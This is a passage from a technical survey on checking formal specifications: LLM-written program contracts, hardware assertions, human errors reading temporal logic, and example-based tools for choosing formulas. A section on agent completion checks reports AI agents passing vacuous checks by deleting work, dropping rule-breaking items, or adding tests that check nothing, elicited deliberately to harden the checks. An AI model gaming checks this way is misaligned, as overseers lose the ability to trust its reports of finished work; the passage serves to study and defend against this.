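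Across the six models, 107 contracts provably accepted every right output, and testing them on wrong outputs from planted bugs eliminated none. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that contracts that accept every right output are usually precise. However, Gemini attempted a proof for a wrong output only if it first judged that the contract accepted that output, so a mistaken judgment could let a weak contract through.

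### Contracts for programs that already have bugs

People often want a contract because they don't know whether a program is correct. A language model that sees the program may write a contract that describes what the code does instead of what it should do. If the code counts calls answered in *under* ten minutes and the requirement was *within* ten minutes, a contract copied from the code will also wrongly exclude calls answered in exactly ten minutes.

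Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They gave three language models a requirement in English and a C program, without revealing whether the program was correct, and had a verifier check the program against the resulting contract. The benchmark contained 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones, all by human programmers. Leaving out contracts with syntax errors, the verifier accepted the following:

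| Structure of the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 87 of 128 (68%) | 60 of 210 (29%) |
| Branches, no loops | 96 of 160 (60%) | 67 of 325 (21%) |
| Simple loops | 88 of 388 (23%) | 53 of 771 (7%) |
| Nested loops | 6 of 230 (3%) | 5 of 424 (1%) |
| All programs | 277 of 906 (31%) | 185 of 1,730 (11%) |

The verifier could prove almost nothing about correct programs with nested loops, so the low figure for incorrect ones is not evidence of good contracts. Overall, 185 of the 462 acceptances, or 40%, were for incorrect programs. That share is high partly because the benchmark has almost two incorrect programs for each correct one. With equal numbers of each and the same acceptance rates, about a quarter of the acceptances would be wrong.

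Of the 185 contracts that accepted an incorrect program, Wang and colleagues classified 111 as misled by the code and 74 as too weak. They based these labels on test runs, and the labels agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers. Checks for emptiness could catch some of the weak contracts but would usually miss those misled by the code, because a contract that describes a bug exactly can be very strict.

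One remedy is to have the model work out the contract from the English description before it sees the code. By itself, this raised the number of faithful contracts for incorrect programs only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair, guided by verifier feedback and a language-model judge, raised it to 799 of 2,709. But repair can also bring a contract closer to the faulty code's behaviour, and GPT-5.5 produced slightly fewer faithful contracts with repair than without.

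HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about programs in ordinary English, was better than the verifier at recognising correct programs. On a subset of the benchmark, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the incorrect ones. On the full benchmark, the verifier with GPT-5.5's contracts accepted 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the incorrect ones. The verifier's figures count contracts with syntax errors as rejections.

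### Hardware assertions

Chip designers write assertions that must hold at every tick of the clock. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to write these assertions from a chip's documentation. One generated assertion required a counter that is above 1 to be one lower at the next tick. If the counter never gets above 1, the assertion holds whatever the rest of the circuit does.

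LASA screens for vacuous properties before it runs a model checker. Across eight designs, the screen removed 20 of 377 properties that had counted as correct, or about 5%. This is weak evidence of how many were vacuous, because the published prompts just give the language model nine "vacuity rules" and ask for its verdict. The rules are theorems from Kupferman and Vardi's work on vacuity. Five of them concern how much computation a check needs, so an assertion can't obey or break them. One rule does describe a usable test, which amounts to checking a mutant, but somebody has to run it on the actual design.

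LASA already uses a commercial model checker, so it could instead check whether the counter can ever get above 1, just as EF call checks whether a resident can ever call. This reachability check would miss an assertion whose condition can be met but whose "then" part is always true.

The generated assertions weren't all empty, since they exposed five bugs in a flawed version of the OpenTitan chip from a security competition.

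### Completion checks that pass when the work is gone

Many agent frameworks treat a task as finished when the AI agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) instead uses a separate check that the agent can't edit. The paper calls a check vacuous if it passes when the work is missing or empty, so an agent can pass such a check on its first attempt by deleting everything.

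One of their own checks had this fault. The task was to repair a set of accounts, and the check required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions. The agent's instructions prohibited deleting rows, but the check didn't enforce this. Bhardwaj and colleagues now require every original transaction to be present, so an agent also can't pass by deleting only the difficult ones. Requiring only that the ledger not be empty would have allowed that, just as an existence clause failed to protect the three patients in pain.

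In another example, the check itself created the empty set. It was meant to catch invented legal citations, and it searched each document for a pattern built from a list of known law reports. A made-up case cited to a report that wasn't on the list didn't match the pattern. The check therefore found no citations, which made the condition "every citation found is valid" vacuously true.

Bhardwaj and colleagues searched for such faults systematically by damaging finished work on purpose and recording whether the checks rejected it. They also made harmless edits, which the checks should accept. The main tests covered 57 of the 69 tasks in their catalogue. The initial testing exposed 47 faults: 34 checks accepted bad work, 11 reported bad work as a failure of the check to run, and 2 rejected good work. The paper describes all 47 as vacuity, although 13 of them did not involve accepting bad work.

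After repairing the checks, they measured twice:

| How they damaged the work | Damaged work accepted | Harmless edits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied the file or replaced it with filler | 0 of 171 | 0 of 62 |
| Kept the structure and removed the content | 14 of 60 (23%) | 0 of 35 |

The zero in the first row is unsurprising because the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide their repairs. For the second row, they left the checks unchanged and used new kinds of damage. Ten of the 14 failures involved a check on an emptied collection, such as "every dataset's licence is on the approved list", and three involved documents with headings but no text. The researchers had already fixed the headings fault in one check without noticing that three others shared it.

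The 23% was measured on deliberately hollowed-out work in one catalogue. It doesn't measure how often agents hand in such work, and other people's checks may be better or worse.

Planting bugs also requires knowing that each one is a bug. The second measurement originally gave 21 failures out of 67, but the researchers then read the requirements and decided that seven of the edits hadn't violated them. One requirement was that no test contain a fixed waiting time. An edit that emptied every test also removed the waiting times, so the check was right to pass. A separate check is needed to determine whether the emptied tests are useful.

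These simple edits can't imitate an agent that understands the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore showed five AI agents the purpose of a task, but not its check, and had them write edits that met the requirement's wording but defeated its purpose. The agents' 38 edits exposed 16 more faults. In three tasks, agents deleted an item that broke the rules instead of correcting it. In another task, which required a test for every module, an agent added a test that didn't check anything.

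An engineer could add a language model as a judge alongside the fixed check. If work must pass both, the system can't accept anything the fixed check rejects, even if the agent manipulates the judge. The judge can only add rejections, and it may reject some good work.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also searched the 2,811 tests for their own software and found 14 that could pass because a collection was empty. Three of these were security tests, including one that checks that no tool accepts a file path, and all three still passed when the researchers disabled every tool. Their search program initially looked only for assertions inside a loop, so it missed tests that collect all violations and then assert that the collection is empty. Those tests also pass when there is nothing to examine.

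## How well people check formulas, and whether examples help

Most of the checks described so far end with a person reading a formula, an interesting witness or a list of warnings and deciding whether the formula matches what the people in the home want. Experiments suggest that people are not very good at this and do better when asked about a concrete case.

### Writing formulas and judging traces

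Greenman and colleagues ran four rounds of surveys over two years. In the first, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another, which helped the team find the ones that people get wrong. In the later rounds, the team gave a selection of these questions to 57 students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who reasoned aloud.

These three groups were wrong more often when translating English into formulas (47%, 28% and 47% of answers) than when translating formulas into English (23%, 15% and 24%).

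Many of the faulty formulas were too weak. The researchers attached 154 labels to the mistakes in the 57 students' formulas. Of these, 47 marked a missing or, less often, superfluous G, and 30 marked some other missing constraint.

One of the questions asked for a formula meaning that a light is on at exactly one moment. In the care home, this could be a rule that the robot gives a sedative exactly once. A typical wrong answer was

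F(dose ∧ X G ¬dose)

which means that at some moment there is a dose, and after it there are no more. The trace "dose, dose, –" satisfies this formula because no dose follows the second one. The correct formula, ¬dose U (dose ∧ X G ¬dose), also rules out earlier doses. Four of the researchers' 58 formulas contained a mistake of this kind, as if F picked out the first dose.

A vacuity check can't detect this mistake in any model. Replacing the first "dose" with "false" or the second with "true" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so both occurrences always count as affecting the result.

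In a follow-up, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys. One survey went to specialists at a research symposium. The percentages of wrong answers in three of the surveys were:

| Group | Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
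|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a course about planning and synthesis, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Specialists at the symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Students who had not yet had a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |

The rows can't be used to rank the groups, because the groups answered different sets of questions and the specialists were short of time. Within each group, judging a trace was the easiest task and writing a formula was the hardest. Part of the gap comes from the format, since judging a trace is a yes-or-no question and guessing is right half the time.

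*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes an online course aid whose users made the same mistakes. They got 23% of 2,261 multiple-choice questions wrong, and a missing G was again the most common reason. When a learner picks the wrong formula, the tutor displays a trace that shows why it is wrong.

### A tendency to approve

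Reviewing a specification is harder than judging one trace, because the reviewer has to decide whether *every* behaviour the formula allows is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with 62 people, most with little or no training in formal methods.

Each participant saw a grid on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and avoid the red team, and a set of signal temporal logic constraints on the blue team's plans. The participant chose one of three answers: the constraints guarantee a win, they allow a loss, or no plan can meet them. Each person judged 30 cases and earned more money for each correct answer. On average they were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

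Some participants saw the constraints as indented English or as a decision tree instead of a formula. They liked the English best, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Before the experiment, Siu and colleagues had looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret. None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

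Participants tended to err by approving the constraints. They were right more often than wrong when the constraints guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than right when the constraints allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. If so, they answered a "there exists" question instead of the "for all" question they were given.

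The habit of checking a formula against imagined good behaviour is especially bad at catching formulas that are too weak, meaning they allow all the good behaviour and some bad behaviour as well. A reviewer who reads G(call → F help) and pictures a robot answering a call will find that the formula is satisfied, and may look no further. The same reviewer is more likely to catch a formula that is too strong, because it may rule out the good behaviour they picture.

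Familiar words may make this worse. Siu and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language, fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real-world things. Readers may do the same with "call" and "help", since in everyday life people help because somebody called.

So far, practice has not made people reliable at checking formulas. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) compared people who learned actively, people who also received feedback, and people who did neither. Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three groups didn't differ significantly.

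### Asking about a case

Siu and colleagues recommend having people compare several specifications and showing them example behaviours. A separating example, which is a situation that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects, does both. When the person writing the specification decides whether the situation should be accepted, they rule out one of the two formulas.

Take the rule "a nurse must check every patient", on the earlier ward with Kim, Lee, Ana and Ben. Suppose that a language model or a colleague has proposed three formulas, in which p ranges over patients, n over nurses and x over everything in the building:

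- ∀p ∃n checks(n, p), "each patient has some nurse who checks them"
- ∃n ∀p checks(n, p), "one nurse checks all the patients"
- ∀p ∃x(nurse(x) → checks(x, p)), the familiar mistake that a chair makes true

Two situations are enough to tell them apart.

| What happened | ∀p ∃n | ∃n ∀p | ∃ with → |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim checked Ana, Lee checked Ben | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| Kim checked Ana, nobody checked Ben | rejects | rejects | accepts |

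A manager who approves of only the first situation wants the first formula. A manager who approves of neither wants a single nurse to do the round. Hardly any manager would approve of both, which is the answer that matches the faulty formula.

The manager can answer without reading any logic, and the first question exposes a swapped quantifier, which no vacuity test can do. An interesting witness might not expose it either, because it could be a case where Kim checks both patients, which all three formulas accept.

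To find the first situation, a program searches for one that satisfies ∀p ∃n and the negation of ∃n ∀p. The smallest such situation is an empty building, which satisfies ∀p ∃n because there are no patients and violates ∃n ∀p because there is no nurse. This example is misleading because a manager who agrees that an empty building breaks no rule selects ∀p ∃n without considering who checks whom. If the search must include at least one patient, the smallest example has two nurses and two patients, as in the first row of the table.

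### Does it work?

The best evidence comes from *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues. Their tool, PICK, obtains several candidates, usually from a language model, and shows the user pairs of examples to accept or reject. Each answer counts for or against every candidate. Two votes against a candidate eliminate it, so one mistaken answer doesn't decide the outcome. A candidate also needs votes in its favour, so it can't win just because the user rejected all the others.

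The researchers tested PICK on crowdworkers with some programming experience. Some tasks involved regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings), and others involved access policies (rules for who may do what with a file or server). A control group chose from a list of candidates without examples. Two other groups judged examples, one with the list in view and one without. Each group had 50 people for each kind of task. The table gives the percentage who reached the right answer.

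| Task | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with a "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to financial documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

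Both groups with examples did better than the control group on every task, and at least one of the two did significantly better on five of the seven tasks. Experience did not make up for the lack of examples. Of the 13 people in the control group for regular expressions who said they used such patterns regularly, none got both the "b" task and the dates right.

Some of the success on dates may come from mistakes that happened to eliminate every candidate, which was the right answer there. In general, people who judge examples seem more likely to reject every candidate. In the access tasks, where a right candidate was always available, each group with examples was two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with nothing. For a safety rule, wrongly rejecting every candidate is still better than accepting a wrong one, because an engineer with no formula knows there is more work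 to do.

The evidence for temporal logic is weaker. Crowdworkers who used PICK found the right LTL formula in 56% of 150 attempts. In two earlier studies, people trained in LTL scored 43% and 44% on the same problems, but they had to write a formula from scratch, while the crowdworkers only had to narrow down a list that contained the right one. No control group used the same list without examples, so it's unclear how much the examples contributed.

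One of the LTL problems was the care robot's rule with a red and a blue light in place of calls and help. It had three candidates, all taken from answers that people gave in the earlier studies. In the care robot's terms, and slightly simplified, they give these results when the last state repeats forever:

| Trace | G(call → F help) | call → F help | G(X call → F help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| –, call, – | false | true | false |
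| call, –, – | false | false | true |
| help, call, – | false | true | true |

The last candidate doesn't cover a call at the first moment and also allows help just *before* a call. Somebody who rejects all three traces casts two votes against each wrong candidate, which eliminates both. In the experiment, participants who found the right formula typically judged eight traces. With nine candidates, they typically judged 14.

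Other work provides weaker support. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot set a dinner table in deliberately ambiguous ways and people judged the results. The specifications it learned had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that its authors, who know logic well, used a tool that generates examples from formulas to help find gaps between their formulas and what they meant. This evidence is anecdotal, but it agrees with the surveys of specialists.

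### Missing candidates and wrong answers

Separating examples can only help the user choose among the candidate formulas. Suppose the manager wants each patient's *own* nurse to do the check. None of the three formulas specifies which nurse is assigned to which patient, so the examples don't either. The manager sees "Kim checked Ana, Lee checked Ben", assumes these are the right nurses, and approves. The tool then returns ∀p ∃n, which is too weak, and nothing in the process has revealed the problem.

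PICK users can add their own examples, and if every candidate fails, they can revise the description and keep their earlier answers. The researchers deliberately didn't test badly worded descriptions. Participants also judged examples against someone else's description, so the results don't show how well people clarify their own wishes.

A program is less likely to leave out the intended formula if it considers every formula up to a certain size. Roy and Huang (2026) do this in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, with up to 5.1 million candidates at a time. Their program keeps the formulas that agree with all the answers so far and asks about a trace on which two of them disagree. It can also ask for a hint in ordinary language, such as whether something required is missing.

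In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another, which is the "alternate response" template from earlier. Given a hint, the program found the formula after 16 questions about traces, compared with 20 without the hint. Across 36 target formulas, it found every one when it compared all the remaining candidate formulas, and it needed fewer than seven questions on average beyond an initial ten.

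The teacher in these experiments was a program that always labelled traces correctly. A person would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong label permanently eliminates the intended formula. If someone misjudges 3% of traces, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 16 in a row right is about 61%. At 8%, the specialists' rate in the follow-up survey, it is about 26%. PICK's two-vote rule offers some protection but requires more questions. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) replace labelled examples with multiple-choice questions because they consider labelled examples too error-prone.

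In the care robot example, all three candidates in the table above accept the trace –, –, –, so a search for differences among them never produces a night without calls. Adding GF help, "help comes again and again", to the list would bring up that trace, because the formula rejects it. But the manager would rightly accept a quiet night, since the trace doesn't show why nobody called. To get a useful question, somebody has to propose a candidate that mentions the plug, such as one that adds G ¬unplugged. The tool can then show a night on which the robot unplugs the button and nobody calls, and the manager can say whether the home would accept it.
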